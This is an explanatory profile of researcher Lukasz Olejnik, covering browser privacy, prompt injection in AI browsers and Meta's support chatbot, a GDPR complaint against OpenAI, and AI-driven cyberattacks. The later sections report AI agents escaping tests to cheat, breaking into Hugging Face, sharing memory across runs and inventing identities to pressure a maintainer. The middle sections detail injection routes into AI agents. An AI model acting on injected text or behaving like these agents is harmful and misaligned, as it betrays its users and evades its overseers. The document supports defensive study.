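# Lukasz Olejnik on AI security, AI agents and cyber warfare

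## Olejnik's career and his book "Philosophy of Cybersecurity"

Lukasz Olejnik is an independent researcher and consultant in cybersecurity and privacy, with degrees in computer science and law. His early work examined how web browsers leak information about their users. He later advised the International Committee of the Red Cross on cyberwarfare. He now often writes about how attackers hijack artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how AI changes cyberattacks, and how cheaply it can produce propaganda.

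A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can also take actions such as browsing, running code and sending messages. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anybody can download and run without the maker's oversight. Two older terms come from security policy. A *cyber operation* is the use of computer intrusion or disruption for military, intelligence or political ends, and an *information operation* is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, often under false identities.

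### Career

Olejnik has a doctorate in computer science from INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, and a master's degree in information technology law from the University of Edinburgh. According to King's College London's profile, *Dr Lukasz Olejnik*, he worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and as a research associate at University College London. His earlier publications were on subjects far from AI, including a 2011 physics paper on using quantum states to query a database privately, a 2014 paper on the sale of user data in online advertising auctions, and a 2021 study of how web trackers exploit the internet's naming system to get past blockers.

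Much of this work fed into the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards. Its members elected Olejnik to the Technical Architecture Group, which is responsible for the general design principles behind those standards. He also worked on the humanitarian consequences of cyberwarfare at the Red Cross in Geneva, and advised on science and new technologies at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In August 2024 he announced in his newsletter, TechLetters, that the Department of War Studies at King's College London had appointed him a visiting senior research fellow.

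### The battery study

As one early study shows, Olejnik takes a feature that looks harmless, works out what information it reveals, and then asks which standard or law should change.

The feature was the Battery Status API, which let websites read the charge of a visitor's battery. It had a sensible purpose, since an online word processor, for example, could save more often when power ran low. A site received the charge level as a number between 0 and 1, whether the device was charging, and the estimated seconds until the battery was full or empty. The May 2012 version of the W3C specification described the effect on privacy as "minimal" but included no analysis to support this.

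*The leaking battery* (Olejnik, Acar and colleagues, 2015) examined the battery data that browsers gave to websites. Firefox on Linux reported the operating system's figure for the battery level without rounding it, so a site might receive 0.932874 when 0.93 would have been enough. Few devices show the same six digits at the same moment. A tracking company with scripts on two websites could therefore match a reading from one with a reading from the other and conclude that both came from the same device, even if the user had deleted all cookies or switched to private browsing in between. In *Battery Status readout as a privacy risk*, Olejnik describes how a tracking script can then match the battery reading of an apparently new visitor with no cookie to an earlier reading and restore the old identifier, which is known as respawning.

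A site could also recover the capacity of the battery, which is more worrying because capacity stays put while the charge level drifts. The level is a simple fraction:

level = remaining charge ÷ full capacity

If the operating system counts charge in whole units, each precise reading fits only some battery capacities. In a simplified example, a level of 0.75 fits capacities of 4, 8, 12 units and so on. A later reading of 0.625 (five eighths) rules out 4 and 12 but leaves 8, 16 and 24. Further readings narrow the list to one realistic capacity, which the tracker can then use as a fixed identifier for the device. Olejnik and his co-authors found the risk much higher for old batteries, presumably because wear gives each one a different capacity.

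The remedy was to round the number, which did not make the feature less useful. Mozilla accepted the bug report and fixed Firefox. Google also capped the precision in Chrome, although Chrome had not been leaking. The updated specification included non-binding advice for browser makers to expose less precise values, consider asking the user's permission, switch the interface off in private browsing, and tell the user when a site reads it. Rounding did not end the problem, because even a two-digit level, combined with the two time estimates, left something like millions of possible states.

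*Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) describes how browser makers later removed the interface, mostly because of what other people did. In January 2016 Englehardt and Narayanan, both at Princeton, searched the million most popular websites and found two scripts, on a total of 22 sites, that used battery readings for fingerprinting, which means identifying a device by its combination of properties. In May 2016 Uber disclosed that customers with a low battery were more willing to accept its higher "surge" prices, and people began to worry that companies would charge more to anyone whose phone was running out of power. In October Mozilla announced that it would withdraw the interface from websites altogether. The developers of WebKit, the engine used by Apple's Safari, deleted it too. As far as the three researchers could establish, no browser maker had removed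 a whole feature over privacy before.

In November 2016 they counted what was left on the home pages of the 50,000 most popular sites. Some 841 of these used the interface, nearly always through a script from an outside company. Of 33 such companies, 16 used battery data for tracking and 8 for the purposes its designers had in mind; the researchers could not classify the other 9. The trackers' scripts sat on 347 sites. They were cruder than the attack of 2015, which rounding had closed by then. A script from Augur, a seller of "cookieless tracking", just read the charge level and added it to a long list of fonts, plugins and screen properties. So the mathematically interesting attack won a small repair, and it took plain counting of who used the feature, and for what, to justify removing it. (The people who found the flaw also wrote its history, which calls for a little caution. But the browser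 makers' decisions are on public record, and Chrome still offered the interface in March 2017.)

The recommendations also apply to other technologies. Olejnik and colleagues wanted reviewers to test working software as well as read the specification, because this flaw arose where the browser fetched a number from the operating system, and a reader of the specification was unlikely to spot it there. They wanted someone to check, soon after a feature's release, how it was being used in practice. They also wanted specifications to warn web developers, since developers are the ones who must comply with data protection law.

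Olejnik had already worked this way on the ambient light sensor, which tells a website how bright the room is. As an invited expert at the W3C, he took part in a review of its design, implementation and source code, and Chrome and Firefox then moved to round the readings. In *Exfiltrating data from the browser using battery discharge information*, Olejnik lists this sensor and the proximity sensor among his earlier subjects, and mentions that light readings had made it possible to steal a user's browsing history.

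### "Philosophy of Cybersecurity"

*Philosophy of Cybersecurity* reflects the same way of thinking but contains almost no measurement. Olejnik wrote it with Artur Kurasiński, a Polish entrepreneur and technology blogger. The academic publisher PWN released the Polish original, *Filozofia cyberbezpieczeństwa*, in 2022. CRC Press published the English edition on 18 September 2023, although the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue dates it 2024.

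Olejnik explains in *My cybersecurity book* that by "philosophy" he means knowing how to think about threats, including what news to ignore as noise, and that *Philosophy of Cybersecurity* is not an academic treatise. The book's central claim is that cybersecurity has become a matter of the security of whole societies. Olejnik and Kurasiński base this claim on society's dependence on computers. Computers gradually spread into transport, hospitals, power supply and weapons, and most users never noticed how much came to depend on them, because they only want things to work. Any of these systems can fail by accident, and once one is connected to a network, someone may also make it fail remotely.

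*Philosophy of Cybersecurity* gives the example of a modern tram. Its screens show advertisements that someone has to be able to change, so the designers build in a way to access the screens from outside, which an intruder may also find. A good design confines the intruder to the screens, but a bad one also lets them reach the ticket machines, where they could make a fifteen-minute ticket valid for a hundred years.

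Olejnik and Kurasiński then ask whether security keeps pace with complexity, and sketch several possible curves. In two, complexity grows faster than security, and the risk to society rises. In another, the two grow roughly in parallel, and in the most hopeful, engineers solve the security problem for good. They tentatively consider parallel growth the most realistic expectation, and add that many systemic changes are under way.

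The rest of the book applies this outlook to passwords, then to hospitals and power grids, and finally to elections and war. The second chapter, *Cyber threats and the necessary clarifications*, treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. It also explains the "kill chain", a standard model that breaks an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance through delivery and exploitation to the attacker's final goal. The chapters on states are the most distinctive. In them, Olejnik rejects the common idea that cyberspace is a grey zone without rules, and works out scenarios in which a cyber operation destroys equipment, kills people or starts a war. They also include an escalation ladder, a ranked series of steps by which a conflict could grow, with cyber operations among them. Olejnik is consistently sceptical of sensational reports. One heading in the English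 edition uses the phrase "give it no credence" about the old tale of a sabotaged Siberian pipeline, and the part on Ukraine in 2022 has a subsection on the absence of a "cyber-apocalypse".

The book contains very little about AI. The table of contents of the Polish edition lists one subsection on it, "Artificial intelligence", which starts on page 32 of nearly 190, and the subject changes to human rights by page 33. The English edition keeps the subsection under the title "Artificial Intelligence and risk". The book thus treats AI as one kind of risk among several, for about a page, and AI appears in no other heading in the Polish contents. Olejnik's own long description of the book doesn't mention AI. His views on AI agents appear in his later writing.

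Several of the book's general claims also date from before AI agents could do much, so they need rereading. The first chapter, *Introduction to the philosophy of cybersecurity*, describes a field in which outsiders can acquire expert knowledge through talent and time. A later heading defines security as an increase in the attacker's costs. Both ideas depend on skilled human labour being scarce, and that has changed. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how in 2026 an OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in its test environment, got out, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The attackers in the second chapter (activists, criminals, state units) are all groups of people. The guess about parallel lines is even less certain, since AI can speed up both attack and repair, and the 2022 curves don't show which will gain more.

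The book's tools have aged better than its forecasts. Readers can still use the kill chain to identify which stages an AI agent now carries out by itself, and the risk formula to consider whether AI has raised the likelihood of an attack or the damage it does. Olejnik hoped that the book would still hold up after ten years or so, and it may well do so as a way of sorting threats.

### Where his views appear

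Olejnik publishes in many places, but his research papers deserve the most weight because they set out methods and data that others can check. His standing as a researcher rests mainly on his work on web privacy.

His blog, *Security, Privacy & Tech Inquiries*, is not peer-reviewed, but the analysis is his own. It can be very specific, as in a post where Olejnik wonders why a Russian buyer of hacking tools would want some for electric-vehicle charging stations. Fourteen posts appear under *Posts for "AI"*. One is a technical reading of the EU's draft AI rules. Another describes his experiments with locally run models for privacy work, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. In the title of a third, he says that filling social media with indistinguishable AI bots is illegal under the EU's AI Act. He has legal training, but this should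 count as an opinion until a court or regulator has ruled.

Olejnik's roughly weekly newsletter, TechLetters, needs the most care because it mixes his own remarks with a round-up of reports by companies, governments and journalists. The title of an April 2025 issue includes the words "AI cyberattacks won't be a game changer for now", and it is not clear from the title alone whether the forecast is his or comes from one of those reports. Elsewhere he plainly speaks for himself, as in July 2025, when he called the misbehaviour of the chatbot Grok "an example of the public safety risks emerging in the AI era". The dates matter as much as the authorship, because AI systems in early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

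He has also written opinion articles for *Wired* and *Foreign Policy*, according to the author's note in Olejnik and Kurasinski, and he often comments in the international press. These pieces are short and meant to persuade. His complaint against OpenAI over personal data is a more formal kind of advocacy, since a complainant argues one side of a case. His later book, *Propaganda*, covers information operations at full length, as the first book did for cybersecurity.

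## Risks to users: hijacked AI agents and personal data

### Prompt injection

An attacker can hijack an AI agent through the web pages or email it reads. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, the language model follows text as an instruction when it was only meant to read it.

The weakness arises because a model receives all its input as one stream of text. That stream includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the software fetches to fulfil the request, such as a web page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but a well-chosen sentence can overcome this learned tendency. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands separately from user data, but a language model has no second channel that would allow this.

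An *AI browser* is a web browser in which an AI agent reads pages and acts with the user's logged-in accounts. Suppose a user asks one to summarise a product review, and the reviewer has included a sentence asking the assistant for the newest message in the user's mailbox. The browser copies the review, including that sentence, into the model's input. The model may then produce a command to open the mailbox, just as it would if the user had asked, and the browser carries it out. The mail provider has no reason to refuse the request, because it comes from the user's own browser with the user's own login.

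Browsers have long stopped a script on one site from reading a user's data on another. That rule doesn't protect against a hijacked AI agent, because the agent acts as the user, who is allowed to visit any site.

### Ways into an AI browser

In *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, Olejnik goes through the places where an outsider's text can enter these browsers. The post is undated but covers Atlas, the browser OpenAI released in October 2025. He collects recent demonstrations of attacks, mostly against Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and draws his own conclusion from them.

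The simplest way to hijack an AI assistant is to hide instructions in a web page. An attacker can put them in invisible code, in text nearly the same colour as the background, or in an image's written description. The user doesn't see them, but Comet reads them when asked for a summary. It can then display a message the attacker chose, followed by a normal-looking answer that hides the manipulation. The attack works just as well in shared documents, where the text comes from a colleague the user trusts. It also works if the user takes a screenshot containing very faint text and asks Comet about it, because character-recognition software extracts the text and the assistant may follow it. In some browsers, an attacker can use visible text, because the browser sends it to the model with the user's request as soon as the user tells the assistant to visit the page.

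An attacker can also use a link, by writing an instruction into the part of the web address that normally carries a search query. Clicking the link has the same effect as typing the instruction. The attacker can use this to make the assistant write out things it handled earlier, such as draft emails or meeting details, in an encoding that filters fail to recognise. Atlas has a related problem because its address bar accepts both web addresses and commands to the AI. The attacker supplies text that looks like a link but contains a deliberate fault and plain-language instructions. When the user pastes it in, Atlas can't open it as an address, so it treats the whole string as the user's command.

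A hostile web page can add a note to ChatGPT's Memory, a set of notes that ChatGPT loads into every new chat. The page uses cross-site request forgery, making the browser send ChatGPT a request in the background with valid credentials because the user is already logged in. Every later chat, on any device, starts with the attacker's note until the user finds and deletes it. Olejnik considers the practical risk higher in Atlas, whose users are normally logged in and whose protection against phishing is weaker.

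Olejnik concludes that AI browsers move the point of failure "from code to intent". A conventional browser attack exploits a programming error, and patching the error stops it. An AI browser can work exactly as designed and still treat text written by someone else as the user's instructions.

This applies very well to hidden text, screenshots and ordinary pages, because the product is meant to read them, but less well to the other attacks. A developer can make the browser ask before it runs an instruction that arrived in a link, or show an error when an address is malformed. Defences against cross-site request forgery existed before AI browsers. Conventional patches could therefore block perhaps half of the routes on Olejnik's list. Attacks through these routes can now do more damage, because an agent may act on a sentence that an intruder slipped into a notes field, which previously would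 have had no effect.

### The Instagram takeovers

By June 2026, Olejnik had written about an attack with real victims. His TechLetters piece *Prompt injection takes Instagram AI bot. Autonomous cyber gets cheap?* describes how attackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to take over the Instagram accounts of well-known people, brands and institutions. The attacker gave the chatbot the account's username and asked it to link the account to a new email address that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then use that address to receive the confirmation code and reset the password. The code showed that the person in the chat could read the new mailbox, but they never had to prove that they owned the account.

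The basic mistake, in Olejnik's words, was "using LLM as a security boundary" (an LLM is a large language model). A security boundary is a point where a system decides whether to allow a request, and it has to work even when the person asking is persistent and lying. A language model produces a plausible reply to a conversation, so a persuasive conversation can change the reply.

He also calls this the first cyberattack in history to use prompt injection, which is wrong. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports that anybody could file in its public code repository. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could hijack this agent through the title of a bug report and, in a few further steps, obtain the keys Cline used to publish its software. Khan named the attack Clinejection. Within days somebody used a stolen key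 to release a tampered version of Cline's program, which installed another AI agent on the computers of developers who updated. The theft of publishing keys is certainly a cyberattack. Earlier still, in September 2022, Twitter users hijacked a bot that promoted remote work and made it post absurdities, though that prank may not count as a cyberattack. The Instagram case may still be the first in which many ordinary users lost their accounts through prompt injection, if that is the right name for it.

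That name may not be right. As TechLetters describes the attack, the attacker was the chatbot's user and made the kind of request the chatbot was built to handle. Nobody hid an instruction in material that the chatbot was supposed to read only as data. A simple test is to replace the chatbot with a web form that has the same powers. A form that let anybody change the email address on any account by typing in a username would have failed in the same way, with no AI involved. The hidden-text attack on Comet would not work on a form, because a form does not read web pages and follow instructions in them.

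The flaw in Instagram's case looks like missing authorisation. But Olejnik writes that the attackers manipulated and "convinced" the chatbot, which may mean that Meta had told it to check ownership and they persuaded it not to. In that case, injection would have played some part. His diagnosis holds either way, because a check that a model can be persuaded to skip is not a security boundary.

Both kinds of failure are versions of the "confused deputy" problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. Meta's chatbot likewise used its powers for someone who had no right to them.

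### Remedies

Olejnik says much less about remedies than about attacks. In the browser post, he mentions only that users can inspect and purge the Memory. The Instagram item implies a second remedy, verifying the owner independently of the chatbot before changing the account. This would have stopped the attack, because an ordinary program could send a code to the old email address and refuse the change without it, whatever the attacker had persuaded the chatbot to do.

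The same check does little to protect someone using an AI browser, because they have already logged in. The bank or mail provider can confirm that a request comes from the account holder's session, but it can't tell whether the request originated with the account holder or with a web page. Olejnik's phrase about security boundaries is therefore a complete answer for the support chatbot but only a partial one for the browser.

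*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program. The other reads the untrusted pages and messages, but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Conventional software runs the plan, records where each piece of information came from, and checks that record against a set of rules before every action. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a web page. Hostile text can still make the reading model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the plan. However, somebody has to write the rules, and a plan made in advance is poorly suited to open-ended browsing, where the next step often depends on what the last page contained.

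Meta had itself published a cruder rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. It advised that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: the ability to process untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The support chatbot, as Olejnik describes it, had all three. So does an AI browser with access to the user's mail, and much of its appeal lies in the combination. In practice, the rule therefore means that the user must approve important actions, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

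All these proposals share Olejnik's premise that the model itself can't be the guard.

### The complaint against OpenAI

A model can also mishandle personal data with no attacker involved, and Olejnik took this problem to a regulator. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT for his biography. The answer listed a 2020 paper with the wrong title and date and credited him with articles he had not written. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik objects to calling such output a "hallucination" and prefers to call it false data. He stresses that he is not an activist and had never filed a complaint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, before.

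On 27 March 2023 he wrote to OpenAI to ask what data it held about him, where the data came from and by what logic it processed them. He also asked it to correct the biography. The correspondence went on until June. On 29 August his lawyer, Maciej Gawronski, whose firm took the case without a fee, filed a complaint with Poland's data protection authority, the UODO. Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, alleges breaches of five provisions:

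| GDPR article | What it requires | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | Lawful, fair and transparent processing | OpenAI ignored the GDPR when training its models and gave evasive answers |
| 12 | Clear replies, and help for people in using their rights | OpenAI sent many links and general statements but few specifics |
| 15 | Access to one's data and to information about their use | OpenAI left out the data used for training |
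| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data | OpenAI declined to correct the biography |
| 25(1) | Data protection built in from the design stage | OpenAI released a product that could not honour these rights |

Olejnik asked the authority to open proceedings and order OpenAI to give him access to his personal data and correct it. He also asked it to make OpenAI hand over its data protection impact assessment, a document in which a company assesses the risks of its data processing in advance.

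OpenAI responded to the correction request by saying that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which may not be the accurate one. It said it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from producing his name at all. In response to the access request, it sent a document covering his account details, billing information, IP address, chat history and similar records. Gawronski points out that the document contained nothing about training data, although OpenAI acknowledged that such data include personal information. This seems to be the strongest part of the complaint, since Article 15 first gives people the right to learn whether a company is processing their data at all. The complaint also relies on a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that companies must normally name the actual recipients of personal data. OpenAI had listed only categories of recipients.

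The argument about correction is harder to judge. A language model stores numerical settings that make some sentences about Olejnik more likely than others, so it has no record of him that somebody could edit, as a conventional database would. Gawronski answers that OpenAI can already block a name, so it can evidently filter output and could check new text against a list of reported errors. This is reasonable up to a point, but blocking a name means matching a string of letters, whereas a correction filter has to recognise a false claim in any wording and any language. The complaint's fallback position is that if correction really is impossible, OpenAI should have consulted the regulators about it.

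Two other points in the complaint are weak. ChatGPT had told Olejnik that he was male and, when he asked how it knew, described an analysis of photographs and biographies. The complaint treats this description as evidence of what the system did, but it is better read as generated text, no more reliable than the invented paper. The complaint also emphasizes a contradiction in an email of 6 May, in which OpenAI wrote that it "does process any personal data using automated decisions" with legal effects, and then argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it. The grammar suggests that OpenAI had left out a "not", and it later amended the statement accordingly.

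Another question was which country's regulator should decide. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in that country, and OpenAI had a unit in Ireland. Gawronski argued that OpenAI made the real decisions about ChatGPT in the United States, so the Polish regulator could act on its own. The French regulator had used the same reasoning to fine Google in 2019.

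The UODO took up the case, as Reuters reported on 21 September in *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns* (2023). Two months later Gawronski (2023), in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*, told the authority that his client cared more about better protection in future than about findings on past violations. The letter listed questions for OpenAI, including whether it had tried to build a way to correct data and whether it had looked at "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data from a trained model. Olejnik accepts in his blog post that such removal may not yet be possible, and asks whether anyone is at least working on it. He took the same approach to the battery interface, where he wanted the design changed.

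The outcome is unclear. In May 2025 the authority's president said in an interview that a decision would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*), but no such decision appears in the public sources consulted since. In *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych* (Witowski, 2026), the president reviewed his two years in office and named a ban on fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms and several cases about banks, but not OpenAI. UODO's *Report on the activities of the President* (2026) records 2,020 decisions on individual complaints in 2025, and its published summary does not mention the case either. The summary could easily have omitted one decision among thousands, though it would probably have included a ruling against ChatGPT.

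### Local models and the Model Context Protocol

In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik warns that people send passwords, medical details and business secrets to chatbots on other companies' servers, sometimes through several intermediaries, and can't verify what happens to the data there. He writes that regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act, offers little protection, though he has filed a GDPR complaint himself. He suggests running an open-weight model on one's own computer instead, so that the data never leave it. He admits that this takes some skill and a powerful computer, with at least 64 gigabytes of memory, and that most users will find it impractical for now.

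In a small experiment described in *Playing with Model Context Protocol and local Large Language Models*, Olejnik ran Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his own computer and connected it to a tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server first sends the model a list of its tools and the input each one needs. When a user types something, the model chooses a tool and sends a request, and the server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model uses in its answer. Olejnik's server had two tools. One masked email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and US social security numbers, which it found by their typical patterns. The other gave a text a privacy risk score from 0 to 10.

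In one of Olejnik's examples, the tool masks the email address, phone number and card number in a short message but not the writer's first name. In another, the input is "kitty 111". The model's reasoning includes the possibility that this is a username, but the tool finds no personal data and returns a score of 0, and the model repeats that result to the user. The GDPR counts names and online identifiers as personal data when they point to an identifiable person. Olejnik says that the patterns are basic and that a real product would need better ones, so the experiment shows how to connect a model to such a tool but not that the tool anonymises text reliably.

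His claim of "100% privacy" for the local model holds only while every part of the setup stays local. MCP can just as easily connect a model to a remote server, and anything the model sends there leaves the machine. The model also reads the full message before it calls the masking tool. This does no harm when the model is local, but a cloud model would already have received the unmasked text. To use a cloud model safely, a user would have to mask the text on their own computer first and send only the result.

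Running a model at home doesn't prevent prompt injection either. A local agent that reads a hostile page and can send email is open to the same hijacking as Comet. Running models locally also wouldn't have prevented the errors in Olejnik's biography, since an open-weight model can also attribute nonexistent papers to him, and can do so on thousands of computers whose owners he can't contact.

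## AI in cyberattacks and the law of war

Attackers can hijack other people's AI agents and also run their own. Olejnik's view of how much this helps them changed sharply between April 2025 and June 2026. His thinking about the law goes back to his time at the Red Cross.

### From April 2025 to June 2026

In the 7 April 2025 issue of TechLetters, *Solving the (!) 25-YEAR-OLD PRIVACY BUG in web browsers*, Olejnik forecast that AI cyberattacks "won't be a game changer for now". He supported this with two sentences, saying that current models were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that defences would have to keep improving as AI advanced. Both sentences closely follow the wording of a Google DeepMind paper he links to, and he gives no reasons beyond those in the paper.

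Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, gave 50 hacking exercises to Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands, which are more likely to ruin a long task than a short one. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of something that had already failed. The researchers concluded that AI mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

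Olejnik's summary covered present-day models in general, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues judged only that "this model" lacked the necessary skills. They had also limited the model to 30 commands per exercise, so it might have scored higher with a larger limit. They warned that the main danger was a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to need time and experts, which is close to what Olejnik argued a year later.

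The "for now" did not last long. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) describes how suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into several. Experts had estimated that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can reliably complete by how long they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend too. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length would have grown about eightfold between Olejnik's two statements.

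The second statement came in June 2026, in *Prompt injection takes Instagram AI bot*, the TechLetters issue that also covered the Instagram takeovers. Olejnik writes that AI can "absolutely" carry out autonomous attacks on company networks and government systems, and that this can cost less than using people. He doesn't mention the earlier forecast or explain why he changed his mind. The passage begins with the word "Draft", so he may not have meant the wording to be final. The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the 2025 forecast was about whether AI gave attackers new abilities, and the 2026 statement was mostly about the price of abilities they already had.

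### The harness argument

Olejnik thinks a model's *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work, matters more than the model itself, and he dismisses talk of the "magic hacking powers of this and that model". An intrusion is a long series of small decisions, and a model working alone easily loses track of them. A good harness records what the model has found, helps it choose which leads to follow, and lets it recover from failures. The model can then succeed by exploiting ordinary weaknesses that the victim should already have fixed. Designing the harness takes expertise, but afterwards an attacker can use it against many targets with much less specialist work.

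He also concludes from this that freely available open-weight models are good enough for the job, so the safeguards that AI companies put on their own products can't prevent it. Because each attempt costs so little, he thinks defenders should expect attempts to be continuous, "but also noisy before they become perfected", meaning easy to notice.

By June, others shared this view. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is no longer possible to limit the strongest capabilities to well-meaning users, and reports a warning that month from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

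Olejnik was right about the price of open-weight models, but premature about their ability if he meant that they could carry out an attack from start to finish. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In April, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI put the open models four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek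 V4-Pro. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a better harness might have taken GLM-5.2 past step 11.

The claim that the harness matters more than the model is harder to defend. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unless AISI gave the models very different tools, which would defeat the purpose of comparing them, the improvement came from the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, also reports a gain from the newer model, with the success rate on its hard challenges rising from 17% for GPT-5.6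 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra.

A weak model in a good harness may well be enough against a badly defended network, and many networks are badly defended. The outcome still seems to depend mainly on how capable the model is when the network is hardened.

### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during tests by companies and AISI. Olejnik covered three sets of these incidents in two August issues, mostly summarising the investigators' reports.

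The best-known case is the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. According to TechLetters' *Anthropic and OpenAI release rogue AI agents*, it took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or some 160 an hour. The agent rebuilt its tools when defenders blocked it, and it also broke into a customer of another company, Modal. Olejnik describes it as a "persistent, adaptive cyber operator" and notes that thousands of faint signals can overwhelm conventional defences. This complicates his remark about noise two months earlier, since noise helps defenders only if they can pick out what matters. Hugging Face wanted AI to help with its response, but the leading American labs' models refused, so it used a version of GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that worry Olejnik in attackers' hands.

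The same issue describes how Anthropic's models attacked three real organisations during hacking exercises because a misconfigured test environment had a live internet connection. One model continued after inferring that it was probably inside a real production system, while another broke into a target and then stopped. The word "rogue" in the headline is a little misleading, because the text describes what was largely a failure to seal off a test.

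Later in August he returned to the OpenAI case. TechLetters' *AI agents coordinate hacking* attributes it to many agents, which had turned an internal software repository into a message board with hundreds of thousands of messages. They used it to share discoveries, and they reused access from earlier runs. OpenAI had inadvertently given them a memory that persisted between runs. This is the best evidence for the harness argument in any of these issues, because shared memory is part of the harness, and it let all later agents use what one agent had discovered.

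In 10 of 122 runs of AISI's tests, AI agents took unsanctioned actions online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Olejnik writes that the tests "literally kind of invited the agents to do this". He points out that no agent escaped from anything, since the testers had enabled internet access, disabled the safety classifiers and set up no real-time monitoring.

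He is right about the opportunity, but the agents misbehaved in only about 8% of the runs, so opportunity can't be the whole explanation. AISI treated it as both kinds of failure. It tightened the security of its tests, and in October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, with a title that refers to "alignment failures". In September it had reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than OpenAI's previous models. Better containment would have protected the strangers these agents contacted, but it would not have changed the agents' behaviour.

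### Will AI change conflict between states?

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects AI to change conflict between states least of all. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) distinguishes efficiency (doing more with less) from effectiveness (reliably getting into the chosen target, staying unnoticed and achieving a strategic aim). Defenders depend on detection, which language models do well because they find patterns in large amounts of data. Attackers depend on deception, which the models do badly because they tend to reproduce what they have seen. The most valuable targets also tend to have the largest networks, which give the defenders' AI more data to work with. Maschmeyer therefore expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes, and criminals attacking poorly protected victims to gain the most from AI.

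The cases up to early 2026 fit this fairly well. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but the campaign failed against most of its roughly 30 targets and relied almost entirely on well-known tools. A small group needed more than 1,000 prompts to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government with AI, and human hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much a month earlier. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that most AI-assisted attacks use existing methods and that AI makes them faster, cheaper and more accessible.

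Olejnik would accept much of this, since his June argument is mainly about cost and known weaknesses. The two disagree over the word "perfected", because Olejnik expects the clumsiness to pass, while Maschmeyer considers it intrinsic to language models.

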